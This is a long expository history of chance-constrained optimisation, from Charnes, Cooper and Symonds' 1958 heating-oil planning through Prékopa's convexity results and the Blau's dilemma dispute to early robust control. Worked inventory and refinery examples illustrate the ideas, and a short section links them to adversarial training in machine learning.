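# Chance-constrained optimisation, robust control and the origins of probabilistic robustness in machine learning

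## What it means for a constraint to hold with high probability

Chance-constrained optimisation is the branch of mathematical optimisation in which decisions must satisfy a requirement with at least a stated probability, such as 95%. The main alternative, worst-case design, requires decisions to satisfy it in every case within a stated range. Power companies use chance constraints to keep the risk of a supply shortfall below a set level. Küçükyavuz and Jiang (2021), in *Chance-Constrained Optimization under Limited Distributional Information*, list other uses, including limiting stock-outs in supply chains, losses on investment portfolios and lost packets in communication networks.

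Charnes, Cooper and Symonds introduced the idea of requiring a constraint to hold with high probability in 1958, in work on planning heating oil production. Control engineers took it up when worst-case design proved too cautious or too hard to compute. It later appeared in machine learning, where some researchers ask that a model give the right answer under most small changes to its input, but not necessarily all. The newer work clearly resembles the older, but tracing how much of it descends from the older work depends on a few definitions.

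### Three ways to treat an uncertain constraint

An uncertain constraint is a condition g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 that involves a decision x, which must be made now, and a quantity ξ, which is not known until later. For example, a supplier must decide in the morning how many units x to stock, before knowing the day's demand ξ. The supplier wants demand not to exceed stock, so g(x, ξ) = ξ − x. We assume demand is normally distributed with mean 100 and standard deviation 10.

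The condition ξ ≤ x cannot be used on its own to choose x, because x must be chosen before ξ is known. *On the algorithmic solution of optimization problems subject to probabilistic/robust (probust) constraints* (Berthold, Heitsch and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a baker who has to bake before the customers arrive. Choosing x requires a rule that removes ξ from the condition, and three such rules are common.

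One is to require the condition on average:

E[ g(x, ξ) ] ≤ 0

Lisser (2020) writes the constraint in this form in *On chance constrained optimization*, while Berthold and colleagues replace ξ with its mean and require g(x, E[ξ]) ≤ 0. The two versions agree when the condition is linear in ξ. The supplier's condition is linear, so both versions require a stock of at least 100. A supplier with exactly 100 units runs out on half of all days.

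Worst-case design goes to the other extreme:

g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 for every ξ in a stated set U

If U contains every value that a normal distribution allows, no finite stock is enough, because the distribution gives positive probability to demand above any finite level. If the supplier knows that demand always lies between 50 and 150, a stock of 150 units covers the worst case.

A chance constraint lies between the two:

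P( g(x, ξ) ≤ 0 ) ≥ 1 − ε

The violation probability of a decision x is V(x) = P( g(x, ξ) > 0 ), and the chance constraint requires V(x) ≤ ε, where ε is the permitted violation probability. In the stock-level example, V(x) = 1 − Φ((x − 100)/10), where Φ is the cumulative distribution function of the standard normal distribution. The smallest stock that satisfies the constraint is therefore 100 + 10·Φ⁻¹(1 − ε).

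| Requirement | Stock | Probability of running out |
|---|---|---|
| Demand met on average | 100 | 50% |
| Demand met with probability 95% | 116.4 | 5% |
| Demand met with probability 99% | 123.3 | 1% |
| Demand met with probability 99.9% | 130.9 | 0.1% |
| Every demand from 50 to 150 met | 150 | 0 |
| Every normally distributed demand met | no finite stock | – |

Moving from 95% to 99% requires about 7 more units, and moving from there to 99.9% requires slightly more than that. Removing the last 0.1% of risk requires a further 19 units, which the supplier must hold every day to cover demand that occurs about once in a thousand days. Knowing the bounds of 50 and 150 barely alters the middle rows, since the normal distribution puts less than a millionth of its probability outside them. Nemirovski and Shapiro (2006), in *Convex Approximations of Chance Constrained Programs*, describe a chance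 constraint as a compromise with a requirement that "could be too costly or even impossible" to enforce for all values of ξ. For the supplier, holding 150 units is the costly case, and unbounded demand would be impossible to cover.

Setting ε to zero leads back to worst-case design. *Optimality conditions in control problems with random state constraints* (2023) shows that, if g is continuous in ξ, a constraint holds with probability 1 exactly when it holds for every ξ in the support of the distribution (roughly, the values that ξ can take). However, the same paper has an example in which the conditions that identify an optimal decision for positive ε do not yield the right conditions as ε shrinks to zero. In the stock example, the required amount keeps growing as ε shrinks, but slowly, and is only 147.5 at one failure in a million.

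The mathematics does not determine ε. Küçükyavuz and Jiang give 0.05 or less as typical for cautious decision makers, and *Parallel Optimization* (2026) says the choice depends on the application and how serious a violation would be. Shapiro (2019), in *Stochastic Programming*, shows how prices determine this probability when ordering stock. If an ordinary unit costs c, an emergency unit bought after the stock runs out costs b, and holding an unsold unit costs h, then the order that minimises expected total cost is the level that demand stays below with probability (b − c)/(b + h). With c = 1, b = 20 and h = 0, this probability is 19/20 and the order is 116.4 units. A supplier who requires a 95% chance of meeting demand therefore orders the same amount as one who minimises expected cost when each missing unit costs twenty times the normal price. With the same prices and demand between 50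 and 150, minimising the worst possible cost again gives an order of 150.

### A chance constraint as a statement about a quantile

The figure of 116.4 is the 95% quantile of demand, the level that demand exceeds with probability 5%. In finance the name for such a quantile of a loss is value at risk (VaR). Geng and Xie (2019), in *Data-driven Decision Making with Probabilistic Guarantees (Part I)*, define it for a random quantity Z as

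VaR(Z; 1 − ε) = the smallest t for which P(Z ≤ t) ≥ 1 − ε

Let Z = g(x, ξ), the amount by which the condition fails. If the chance constraint holds, then t = 0 satisfies the inequality in the definition, so the smallest such t is at most 0. Conversely, if the smallest t is at most 0, then P(Z ≤ 0) is at least P(Z ≤ t), which is at least 1 − ε. The chance constraint is therefore equivalent to VaR(g(x, ξ); 1 − ε) ≤ 0. For the supplier, g is demand minus stock, and its value at risk at 95% is 116.4 − x. The smallest stock that satisfies the constraint is therefore 116.4, as in the table.

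A planner can also satisfy a chance constraint through worst-case design, by choosing a set U that contains ξ with probability at least 1 − ε and requiring the condition to hold everywhere in U. The shape of U determines how conservative the resulting decision is. The set of all demands up to 116.4 has probability 95% and leads to a stock of 116.4, the 95% quantile. The symmetric interval from 80.4 to 119.6 also has probability 95% but leads to a stock of 119.6, because half of the 5% it leaves out consists of low demands, which the smaller stock would cover anyway.

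### Individual and joint constraints

Most real decisions have to satisfy several conditions. Suppose the supplier sells two products with the same normally distributed demand and stocks 116.4 of each. Each product runs out on 5% of days, so each satisfies an individual chance constraint at 95%. A customer who wants both products cares about the probability that both are in stock, which the two individual constraints do not determine. At least one product runs out on 5% of days if the shortages always coincide, on 10% if they never do, and on 1 − 0.95² = 9.75% if the two demands are independent.

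A joint chance constraint puts all the conditions inside one probability:

P( g₁(x, ξ) ≤ 0 and g₂(x, ξ) ≤ 0 and … ) ≥ 1 − ε

A joint constraint differs from individual ones in that its conditions must hold together, which *Event Constrained Programming* (2025) describes as an implicit logical AND. Geng and Xie give two ways to reduce a joint constraint to individual constraints. In one, a planner divides ε among the conditions, which works because the probability that at least one condition fails is never more than the sum of the separate failure probabilities. Allowing each product a 2.5% chance of running short gives a stock of 119.6 of each and guarantees 95% for the pair, however the demands depend on each other. That is very close to the 119.5 needed if the demands are independent, but well above the 116.4 needed if they move in step.

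The other way is to require that the largest of the gᵢ(x, ξ) be at most zero. This is exact, because the largest is at most zero if and only if all the conditions hold. The joint constraint then becomes an individual constraint on the maximum, which can again be written in terms of a quantile. *An Empirical Quantile Estimation Approach to Nonlinear Optimization Problems with Chance Constraints* (2022) handles it this way. Geng and Xie warn that taking the maximum can destroy a convenient structure in the original conditions and make the problem harder to solve.

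The gap between individual and joint constraints becomes large when there are many conditions. Berthold and colleagues cite a reservoir whose water level had a 90% probability of staying within its limits at each moment, but only a 32% probability of staying within them throughout the whole period. In *Joint Chance Constrained Programming for Hydro Reservoir Management*, van Ackooij, Henrion and colleagues compared the formulations on a realistic model of a hydroelectric valley, using 24 two-hour steps and a required probability of 80%. They simulated 100 patterns of inflow and counted those in which a level broke its limits at some point. The plan based on mean inflows failed in all 100. The plan with a joint constraint failed in 20, as intended, while individual constraints at 80% led to 29 failures under one model of the inflows and 35 under another.

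Safety cost little in that valley. Under the simpler inflow model, the joint plan earned about 103,950 euros, against 104,780 for the plan that always failed. The team also tried worst-case design over a set containing about 80% of the inflow probability, enlarged to a box for convenience. This produced no failures under the simpler model and four under the other, while a version with a better-fitted box produced one and 21 respectively. These plans earned between 0.4% and 3% less than the joint plan, a modest penalty for the extra safety in some of the runs. More seriously, the worst-case model had no solution for required probabilities above 85%, although the joint constraint still had one.

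### What the formula needs and what it leaves out

A chance constraint needs a probability distribution for ξ. Berthold and colleagues observe that averaging needs only the mean and worst-case design only a range. The extra information is valuable if it is right. If the standard deviation of demand is 15 and not 10, the stock of 116.4 fails on nearly 14% of days instead of 5%, and the supplier could not have detected the error from the calculation. The stock of 150 is still sufficient if demand stays within its bounds, but those bounds are also an assumption.

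Researchers have long disagreed about this trade. *Towards Machine Wald* (2015) collects the complaints from both camps that probabilistic studies rest on assumed densities few people can justify, and that worst-case analysis is sometimes "too pessimistic to be practical" because it ignores how unlikely it is that many independent quantities all turn out badly together. Some problems call for both approaches. In the gas networks that Berthold and colleagues discuss, operators can estimate the distribution of customers' demand from long records, but they can hardly measure the friction inside buried pipes. A mixed constraint then requires that, with probability at least 1 − ε over demand, the network works for every friction value in a stated set.

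Some methods also avoid the need to know the distribution exactly. Geng and Xie describe the ambiguous chance constraint, which must hold for every distribution in a chosen family. Engineers who can only sample ξ can draw random values, called scenarios, and require the condition to hold for each one, accepting a small probability β that the sample is unrepresentative.

A chance constraint does not account for the size of a failure. With normal demand and a stock of 116.4, the average shortage is about 4 units on days when there is one. If demand were instead 300 units on each of the worst 5% of days and unchanged on the rest, the violation probability would still be 5%, the value at risk would still be 116.4, and the same stock would still satisfy the constraint, but each shortage would be about 184 units. Conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average loss over the worst ε share of outcomes,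 would rise. The size of a failure matters when choosing stock levels, because a shortage of 184 units is worse than one of four, but it may not be relevant for a classifier whose answers are either right or wrong.

### Worst-case design in machine learning

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered so slightly that it looks almost the same as the original, yet a model that classified the original correctly now gets it wrong. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, treated the defence against such inputs as a problem of worst-case design, and they trace their formulation through robust optimisation back to the statistician Abraham Wald. Let θ be the parameters of the model, z an input with correct label y, δ a perturbation of the input, and L the loss, which measures how wrong the model's answer is. The aim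 is

min over θ of E[ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ γ of L(θ, z + δ, y) ]

where the expectation runs over the data and γ is the perturbation radius. The parameters θ take the place of the decision x, the perturbation δ takes the place of ξ, and the ball of radius γ is the stated set. Adversarial training is the practical method for this problem: for each training input an attack algorithm searches the ball for the most damaging perturbation it can find, and the model then trains on the perturbed input. Mądry and colleagues used projected gradient descent, which repeatedly moves the input in the direction that raises the loss and pulls it back whenever it leaves the ball. Their best networks reached an adversarial accuracy, meaning the share of test inputs still classified correctly under a stated attack, of more than 89% on handwritten digits (the MNIST dataset) and 46% on small colour photographs (CIFAR10).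 A small value of the true inner maximum would rule out every successful attack within the ball, but the search can miss that maximum, so a high adversarial accuracy is evidence about the attacks that somebody has tried and falls short of the guarantee that the formula describes.

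## 1958 to 1987: heating oil, the first theory and a dispute over its meaning

Mądry and colleagues modelled perturbations as chosen by an opponent who always finds the most damaging one. In the 1950s, Charnes, Cooper and Symonds began by treating the weather as a similar opponent, but abandoned that approach.

### A game against the weather

Oil companies were early users of linear programming, which chooses quantities to minimise a linear cost subject to linear constraints. According to INFORMS's *Chemical and Petroleum*, Charnes and Cooper published a linear programme for blending aviation gasoline with Bob Mellon of Gulf in 1952, and Symonds, then at Esso Standard Oil, presented one for gasoline refining in 1953. Heating oil was harder to plan because demand depended on the weather. *Cost Horizons and Certainty Equivalents* (Charnes, Cooper and Symonds, 1958) lists the other complications: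 several refineries had to share the production, each product came with by-products, storage was limited, and the company had to keep minimum supplies.

Charnes and Cooper, two of the three inventors, explained the turn to probability in a 1972 survey written with Kirby and Raike, *Selected Recent Developments in Chance-Constrained Programming*. The team working for Standard Oil of New Jersey had first modelled the problem as a game against nature. This is a form of worst-case design, in which the company looks for the production plan whose result is least bad under the weather that hurts that plan most. The team used a constrained game, which limits what nature may choose, and found that this worked much better than setting no limits. But the solution still assumed what the survey calls the "clairvoyant malevolence" of nature, whereas real weather does not depend on a company's plans.

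As the major supplier of a product of national importance, the company had a policy of meeting all demand. However, some possible winters would create more demand than its resources could cover. The team discovered that this had already happened several times, and that somebody outside the company had had to take extraordinary measures. No plan could therefore satisfy a constraint requiring the company to meet demand in every possible winter.

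With a chance constraint, the team only had to state how often the policy must hold, and the optimisation determined which winters the plan would fail to cover. Removing the impossible winters from the model by hand would have required the team to choose them in advance. Charnes and colleagues describe the aim as a policy that holds "almost all, but not all, the time", together with a plan the company could carry out.

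### Decisions that respond to what has happened

Charnes and Cooper named the method in *Chance-Constrained Programming* (1959) and presented it as a way of planning over time. They solve for a decision rule, a function that turns what the planner has observed so far into the next decision. The 1972 survey sorts these rules by how much information they use. A zero-order rule ignores all observations, so it is a fixed plan. A linear rule adjusts the decision in proportion to what the planner has seen, and a k-stage rule can depend in any way on the observations available at each stage. A clairvoyant rule uses every random quantity, including future ones.

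Suppose a refiner must cover total demand over two months with probability 95%, and demand in each month is independent and normal with mean 100 and standard deviation 10. Total demand then has mean 200 and standard deviation 14.1, so a refiner who fixes production in advance must make 200 + 1.645 × 14.1 = 223.3 units. A refiner who sets the second month's production after seeing the first month's demand can instead use a linear rule, such as making total production equal to the first month's demand plus 116.4 units. Only the second month's demand is still uncertain at that point, so the rule achieves the same 95% reliability with average production of 216.4 units.

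A refiner who knew demand in advance could produce exactly what customers need, which averages 200 units. The chance constraint would also allow this refiner to produce nothing in the 5% of cases with the highest demand, lowering the average to about 188.5. No company can use such a rule, but Charnes and colleagues found this class of rules useful for calculating bounds and for valuing information.

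The clairvoyant refiner chooses the outcomes in which to violate the constraint. Charnes, Kirby and Raike built a theory on this choice in 1970. They defined a rule's acceptance region as the set of outcomes for which the rule meets the constraint, and showed that, under suitable convexity assumptions, finding the best rule is equivalent to finding the best region with probability at least 1 − ε. They compared this with the theory of hypothesis testing, in which a statistician also divides the possible observations into a region to accept and a region to reject.

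When decisions respond to observations, a chance constraint can apply either to the total probability, calculated before anything has happened, or to the conditional probability after each observation. If it applies to the total probability, a refiner who has seen a very cold first month may run a large risk in the second, provided that the risk after other first months is low enough to compensate. If it applies to the conditional probability, the refiner must offer 95% reliability from every position that can arise. The 1972 survey treats both readings as legitimate and leaves the choice between them to whoever builds the model, which mattered a great deal in the later dispute.

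### Removing the probability when the data are normal

Ordinary optimisation methods cannot handle the condition P(…) ≥ 1 − ε directly. In *Deterministic Equivalents for Optimizing and Satisficing under Chance Constraints*, Charnes and Cooper (1963) derived deterministic equivalents, which are problems that have the same solutions but contain no random quantities. These equivalents were convex and covered a general class of linear decision rules with three objectives: optimising the expected value, minimising the variance, and maximising the probability of reaching a target.

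The simplest case has one linear constraint with random coefficients. Let the decision be x = (x₁, …, xₙ), let b be a fixed limit, and let the coefficient vector a be normal with mean ā and covariance matrix Σ. The requirement is

P( aᵀx ≤ b ) ≥ 1 − ε

For a fixed x, the quantity aᵀx is a weighted sum of jointly normal variables. It is therefore normal itself, with mean āᵀx and variance xᵀΣx. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives

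P( aᵀx ≤ b ) = Φ( (b − āᵀx) / √(xᵀΣx) )

This is at least 1 − ε exactly when the argument of Φ is at least Φ⁻¹(1 − ε), because Φ is an increasing function. Rearranging gives the deterministic equivalent:

āᵀx + Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) √(xᵀΣx) ≤ b

The first term is average use of the limited resource, and the second is a safety margin that depends on the decision. (If xᵀΣx is zero, nothing is random and the condition is just āᵀx ≤ b.)

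Whether an algorithm can solve the problem reliably depends largely on convexity. A set is convex if the straight line between any two of its points stays inside it. When the feasible set and the cost are both convex, a solution that no small change can improve is the best overall. The square root here is the length of the vector Σ^(1/2)x, which is a convex function of x because the length of an average of two vectors is never more than the average of their lengths. Multiplying it by a nonnegative number keeps it convex, and so does adding the linear term āᵀx. The multiplier Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) is nonnegative exactly when ε is at most 1/2, so the feasible set is convex for every such ε. Prékopa, in *Logarithmic Concave Measures and Related Topics*, credits this result to van de Panne and Popp, who proved it in work on finding the cheapest cattle feed that contains enough protein with high probability.

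As an example, suppose a refinery has 100 hours of processing time for two kinds of crude oil. Each batch of either crude takes one hour on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2 hours. The time per batch is the same for all batches of one crude, but the refinery does not know it in advance, and the two times are independent. If x₁ and x₂ are the numbers of batches, fitting the work into 100 hours with probability 95% requires

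x₁ + x₂ + 1.645 × 0.2 × √(x₁² + x₂²) ≤ 100

A refinery that uses only one crude can plan 75.2 batches. With equal amounts of both, it can plan 40.6 of each, or 81.1 in all, because a slow time for one crude can be partly offset by a fast time for the other. If the two times always rose and fell together, the covariance would remove this benefit and the total would be 75.2 for every mixture.

The example also shows that when ε is above 1/2, the plan halfway between two feasible plans can be infeasible. Suppose the refinery wants only a 10% chance of finishing on time. The multiplier becomes −1.28, and the refinery can plan 134.5 batches of either crude alone. The plan halfway between those two has 67.2 batches of each, but its chance of finishing on time is only about 3.5%. This happens because a plan that will probably finish late has a better chance of finishing on time when there is more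 variation, and mixing the crudes reduces variation.

The same formula also describes worst-case design over an ellipsoid. The left-hand side of the deterministic equivalent is the largest value of aᵀx when a can lie anywhere within Φ⁻¹(1 − ε) standard deviations of ā, measuring distance with Σ. For two independent coefficients and ε = 0.05, this ellipse contains only 74% of the probability, but the constraint holds with probability 95% because many of the coefficient pairs outside the ellipse mean short processing times. A planner who required the ellipse to contain 95% of the probability would use a multiplier of 2.45 and could plan only 74.3 batches in equal amounts, instead of 81.1.

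All these figures depend on the normal distribution. Later researchers found larger multipliers that are safe for every distribution with the same mean and covariance.

### Joint constraints and the logarithm

A joint chance constraint is harder, even when the coefficients are fixed and only the demands are random. Miller and Wagner (1965), in *Chance Constrained Programming with Joint Constraints*, studied linear constraints of the form ξᵢ ≤ cᵢᵀx, where cᵢ is a fixed vector and the right-hand sides of the original linear programme supply the random quantities ξᵢ. If these are independent, the joint probability is the product of the separate ones:

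F₁(c₁ᵀx) × F₂(c₂ᵀx) × … × Fₘ(cₘᵀx) ≥ 1 − ε

where Fᵢ is the cumulative distribution function of ξᵢ. Solution methods of the time mostly needed the left-hand side to be concave, which means that its value at the midpoint of two decisions is at least the average of its values at those decisions. Miller and Wagner showed that many distributions of practical importance violate this.

If two independent demands are each spread evenly between 0 and 1, the probability of meeting both from stocks x₁ and x₂ in that range is x₁x₂. This is 0.04 when both stocks are 0.2 and 1 when both are 1, which gives an average of 0.52. At the midpoint, where both stocks are 0.6, it is only 0.36, so the probability is not a concave function of the stocks. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, log x₁ + log x₂, and each term is concave. The constraint log x₁ + log x₂ ≥ log(1 − ε) allows the same stocks as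 the original constraint but has the form that the algorithms need. Miller and Wagner proved that the same step works for an important class of distributions, and *On Chance Constrained Programming Problems with Joint Constraints* (1973) gave a simple condition for it that most distributions of practical importance meet.

The optimiser can then divide the permitted risk unequally between the products. With independent demands, the supplier of two products needed 119.5 units of each for a joint probability of 95%. If one product costs four times as much as the other, the cheapest plan holds about 123.9 units of the cheaper product and 117.3 of the more expensive one. The cheaper product then runs out on 0.9% of days and the more expensive one on 4.2%, and the total cost falls from about 598 to 593 times the unit cost of the cheaper product.

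Independence is a serious restriction in the original application, because a cold winter raises demand for heating oil everywhere at once. Prékopa's theory, from the early 1970s, removed it. He called a probability distribution logarithmically concave, or log-concave, if for all convex sets A and B and every λ between 0 and 1

P( λA + (1 − λ)B ) ≥ P(A)^λ P(B)^(1−λ)

Here λA + (1 − λ)B is the set of all weighted averages of a point in A and a point in B. Roughly speaking, a log-concave distribution cannot put a lot of probability in two separate places and very little in between. It would be impossible to check the condition for every pair of sets, but Prékopa proved that it holds whenever the density has the form e^(−Q) with Q convex. The normal density has this form whatever the correlations between its components, and so does a uniform density on a convex set. Dirichlet, beta and Wishart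 densities also have this form for suitable parameters.

His theorem on chance constraints, with the signs changed to match g ≤ 0, is as follows. If each function gᵢ(x, ξ) is convex in x and ξ together, and ξ has a log-concave distribution, then

h(x) = P( g₁(x, ξ) ≤ 0, …, gₘ(x, ξ) ≤ 0 )

is a log-concave function of x. The set of decisions with h(x) ≥ 1 − ε is therefore convex, for every ε between 0 and 1.

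The proof follows the outcomes that each decision can handle. Let H(x) be the set of values of ξ for which x satisfies all the constraints. Take two decisions x and x′, an outcome ξ that x can handle, and an outcome ξ′ that x′ can handle. By convexity,

gᵢ(λx + (1 − λ)x′, λξ + (1 − λ)ξ′) ≤ λgᵢ(x, ξ) + (1 − λ)gᵢ(x′, ξ′) ≤ 0

The averaged decision can therefore handle the averaged outcome, which means that H(λx + (1 − λ)x′) contains λH(x) + (1 − λ)H(x′). Log-concavity of the distribution then gives

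h(λx + (1 − λ)x′) ≥ h(x)^λ h(x′)^(1−λ)

If h(x) and h(x′) are both at least 1 − ε, the right-hand side is at least (1 − ε)^λ (1 − ε)^(1−λ) = 1 − ε. The averaged decision is therefore feasible too.

Convexity can fail when the distribution is not log-concave. Suppose a company keeps reserves of heating oil in two towns. In 90% of winters neither town needs its reserve, in 5% a cold spell means the northern town needs 100 units, and in 5% a cold spell means the southern town needs 100 units. The company wants both reserves to be sufficient with probability 95%. Holding 100 units in the north achieves this, and so does holding 100 in the south. Halfway between those plans, with 50 units in each town, the reserves cover neither cold spell and the probability falls to 90%. An algorithm that improves a plan by small steps could therefore settle on protecting one town even if protecting the other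 is cheaper.

The functions also have to be convex in x and ξ together. This rules out most constraints with random coefficients, because the product of a coefficient and a decision is not jointly convex. Miller and Wagner had found the joint constraint to be nonconcave in their model with normal coefficients. Prékopa still proved convexity for ε up to 1/2 when the covariances follow a special pattern, for example when the rows of coefficients are independent and their covariance matrices are multiples of one another. For some positive coefficients, such as log-normal returns on investments, replacing the decisions by their logarithms restores joint convexity.

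Convexity guarantees that small improvements lead to the best plan, but each step still requires computing h(x), an integral over many correlated variables. According to the 1973 paper, no efficient numerical method existed for this in the multivariate normal case. Prékopa nevertheless reports that the theory showed some fairly complex models for designing reservoir systems to be convex.

### Blau's dilemma

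While Prékopa was making chance constraints easier to solve, other researchers were asking whether they described sensible decisions. The argument was about the value of information. *The Value of Information and Stochastic Programming* (1970) defines the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) as how much expected profit would rise if the planner knew the uncertain outcomes before deciding. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) is the corresponding gain from imperfect evidence, such as a survey or forecast. EVSI should never exceed EVPI, and neither should be negative, since a planner can always ignore the evidence.

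Blau (1974), in *Stochastic Programming and Decision Analysis*, gave an example in which information appeared to be harmful under a basic chance-constrained model. The expected value of sample information (EVSI) was negative, and the expected value of perfect information (EVPI) was lower still.

The same ordering appears in a small stock problem. Demand is 100 units on 96% of days and 200 on the 4% that are cold. Each unit costs 1, and the supplier must meet demand with probability at least 95%. Without a forecast, stocking 100 units is enough, because that meets demand on 96% of days.

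The supplier could instead have a perfect forecast, with the chance constraint applied to what the supplier knows each morning. On a cold day 100 units cannot be enough, so the supplier must buy 200. Average cost rises from 100 to 0.96 × 100 + 0.04 × 200 = 104, and EVPI is −4. A weaker forecast might warn of half the cold days and give no false alarms. After a warning the supplier must buy 200. Without one, the probability of a cold day is 2/98, or about 2%, so the supplier can still buy 100. Average cost is 102 and EVSI is −2.

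| Forecast | Purchase | Average purchase cost | Days with a shortage | Average cost if each missing unit costs 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100 every day | 100 | 4% | 180 |
| Warns of half the cold days | 200 after a warning, otherwise 100 | 102 | 2% | 142 |
| Perfect | 200 on cold days, otherwise 100 | 104 | 0 | 104 |

The arithmetic is correct. The supplier's extra spending eliminates shortages, but the objective counts only the money spent on stock, and the constraint does not reward reliability above 95%. The constraint also permits shortages on 4% of days only if the supplier does not know in advance which days those will be.

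The supplier in the example may not ignore the forecast and keep buying 100 units every day. That policy was acceptable before the forecast existed and would still cause the same shortages, but the conditional constraint now forbids it on cold days. *Value of Information under Imprecise Probabilities* (2026) finds the same mechanism in a different theory of decisions. Information can have negative value there only when the rules prevent the agent from keeping a policy that ignores it.

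Under the total-probability reading, a forecast cannot have negative value. Every plan available without it remains available, so the best achievable cost cannot rise. This argument fits the framework that Charnes and colleagues had set out in 1972, in which the clairvoyant rules include all the fixed plans. But the total-probability reading leads to strange advice. A supplier with a perfect forecast can buy nothing on cold days and 100 units on all others, for an average cost of 96. Demand is still met on 96% of days, but the forecast is worth 4 only because the supplier can use it to choose when to leave customers without heating.

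Blau's example shows that a chance-constrained model cannot be relied on to value a forecast, but it is not evidence against using a chance constraint for a one-time decision when no further information is expected. Anyone who replans as new information arrives also has to decide which probability the constraint refers to.

Charnes and Cooper replied in *A Comment on Blau's Dilemma in “Stochastic Programming” and Bayesian Decision Analysis* (1975). They treated the negative values and the ranking of sample information above perfect information as separate parts of the dilemma. They also objected to Blau's conclusions about Bayesian and classical statistics, which they thought he had hinted at but not developed. This objection is partly fair, because one can explain the stock example by how the constraint is written, without taking a general position on statistics.

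### Pricing a violation instead

The last column of the table comes from a different model, stochastic programming with recourse. The planner makes a first decision, learns the outcome, and then pays for a second decision that repairs any shortfall. The model minimises the first cost plus the expected cost of repair. If the supplier can buy missing units in an emergency for 20 each, both forecasts have positive value, as information normally does. The weaker forecast is worth 38 and the perfect one 76.

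The supplier buys the same stock under both models in every row of the table. *Chance-Constrained Equivalents of Some Stochastic Programming Problems* (1968) had shown that several problems of minimising an expected loss have equivalents with probability constraints, so this agreement was no surprise. But the models give different answers on whether the supplier should pay for a forecast or pay to avoid one.

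In *Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming*, Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1981) based their criticism on this difference. They adopted Garstka's distinction between mathematical and economic equivalence, and argued that a recourse model loses much of its practical usefulness when it is converted into a chance-constrained one. They also examined published applications and found little evidence that people were using chance constraints with the necessary care. They concluded that the method is "seriously deficient as a modeling technique" and of limited value for computation.

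The critics had good reasons to prefer prices. Choosing ε implies a price for each missing unit, as in Shapiro's ordering problem, and moving from 95% to 99% raises that price from 20 to 100 times the ordinary cost. A manager may regard the two percentages as similar and miss the fivefold difference in price. A recourse model makes the price explicit, and it also distinguishes a shortage of one unit from a shortage of a hundred.

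Recourse requires a remedy and a price for it. The heating oil company had neither when demand exceeded its resources, because the extraordinary measures that ended those crises were outside its control. Charnes and colleagues point out that early work on recourse assumed the second decision could always repair the first, and that Kall only later established conditions for this. They also present the two-stage recourse problem as a special case of chance-constrained programming, with a required probability of one. This is mathematically correct, but it does not answer the economic objection, because the trade-off in the special case is still set by the prices rather than the probability level.

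Charnes and Cooper (1983) argued in *Response to “Decision Problems Under Risk and Chance Constrained Programming”* that their critics had wrongly analysed a very simple artificial example and then used it to condemn the whole method. Hogan, Morris and Thompson (1984) replied in *Reply to Professors Charnes and Cooper Concerning Their Response* that this point was tangential and left their conclusions unchanged. An error in the example would have weakened the general case against the method, but it could not have settled whether practitioners were using the method carefully, which was a question about the published applications.

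Jagannathan's *Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models* (1985) considered planners who do not know the parameters of a distribution but can draw a sample from it before deciding. He used Bayesian methods to derive expressions for the value of such a sample in recourse models, then obtained similar results for chance-constrained models, where he introduced a utility function. With that function, the value of information showed none of Blau's anomalies.

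LaValle objected in *Response to "Use of Sample Information in Stochastic Recourse and Chance-Constrained Programming Models"* (1987) that adding a utility function produces a different problem, so sensible results in that problem could not refute Blau's example about the original one. The stock table supports him on this point. Pricing each missing unit at 20 makes the forecasts valuable, but the supplier is then minimising a cost that was never in the chance-constrained model. In the same issue of *Management Science*, Nau reviewed the exchange in *Blau's Dilemma Revisited* and used a numerical example of Jagannathan's to illustrate how hard it is to explain the value of information within chance-constrained programming.

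## 1980 to 2001: robust control turns from the worst case to random sampling

While operations researchers argued about the value of forecasts, control engineers were approaching chance constraints through uncertainty about the machines they controlled. Engineers call such a machine, which might be an aircraft or a robot arm, the plant. A controller measures what the plant is doing and uses the measurements to correct it. The controller's designer works from a model whose parameters, such as masses and stiffnesses, are known only to within a range. Robust control is the design of controllers that work for every plant in that range.

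The basic requirement is stability, meaning that the plant settles down after a disturbance. In a linear system that does not change over time, the response to a disturbance is built from terms that grow or shrink like e^(λt), where each λ is an eigenvalue of a matrix describing the plant and controller together. The system is stable if all the eigenvalues have negative real parts. Let x be the controller's settings, ξ the plant's parameters, and g(x, ξ) the largest of those real parts. Robust stability then requires the uncertain constraint g(x, ξ) < 0 to hold for every ξ in a stated set.

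A simple example is a plant with a single state s that changes at the rate ξs + u, where u is the controller's correction. If the controller applies u = −xs, the state changes at the rate (ξ − x)s, so g(x, ξ) = ξ − x. This is the same function as in the supplier's problem, with the controller's gain x in place of the stock. Any gain above the largest value of ξ stabilises the plant for every ξ in the range.

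### The structured singular value

With many parameters the worst case is rarely so easy to find. The standard measure, which dates from the early 1980s, is the structured singular value, written μ. To calculate it, an engineer scales each parameter's deviation from its nominal value to lie between −1 and 1, places the deviations on the diagonal of a matrix Δ, and collects the rest of the system in a matrix M that depends on frequency. The system reaches the edge of instability when det(I − MΔ) = 0 at some frequency. At each frequency,

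μ(M) = 1 / (size of the smallest diagonal Δ for which det(I − MΔ) = 0)

where the size of Δ is its largest deviation, and μ is zero if no such Δ exists. If the nominal plant is stable and μ is below 1 at every frequency, the controller stabilises every plant in the range. A peak value of 0.5 means that the smallest destabilising deviation is twice as large as the ranges allow.

The restriction to diagonal matrices matters when, for example, M is a 2×2 matrix with 100 in the top right corner and zeros elsewhere. No diagonal Δ can make the determinant zero, so μ = 0 and the system tolerates deviations of any size in its two parameters. An older test based on ordinary singular values allows Δ to be any matrix. By that test, the system could fail at a deviation of size 0.01, but only through an interaction between the parameters that the real plant does not have.

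In *Stochastic Robustness of Linear Control Systems* (1989), the Princeton engineers Robert Stengel and Laura Ryan wrote that worst-case bounds based on singular values were often too conservative and only weakly related to variations in the physical system. They thought that structured singular values reduced the problem "somewhat".

### Hard to compute and costly to satisfy

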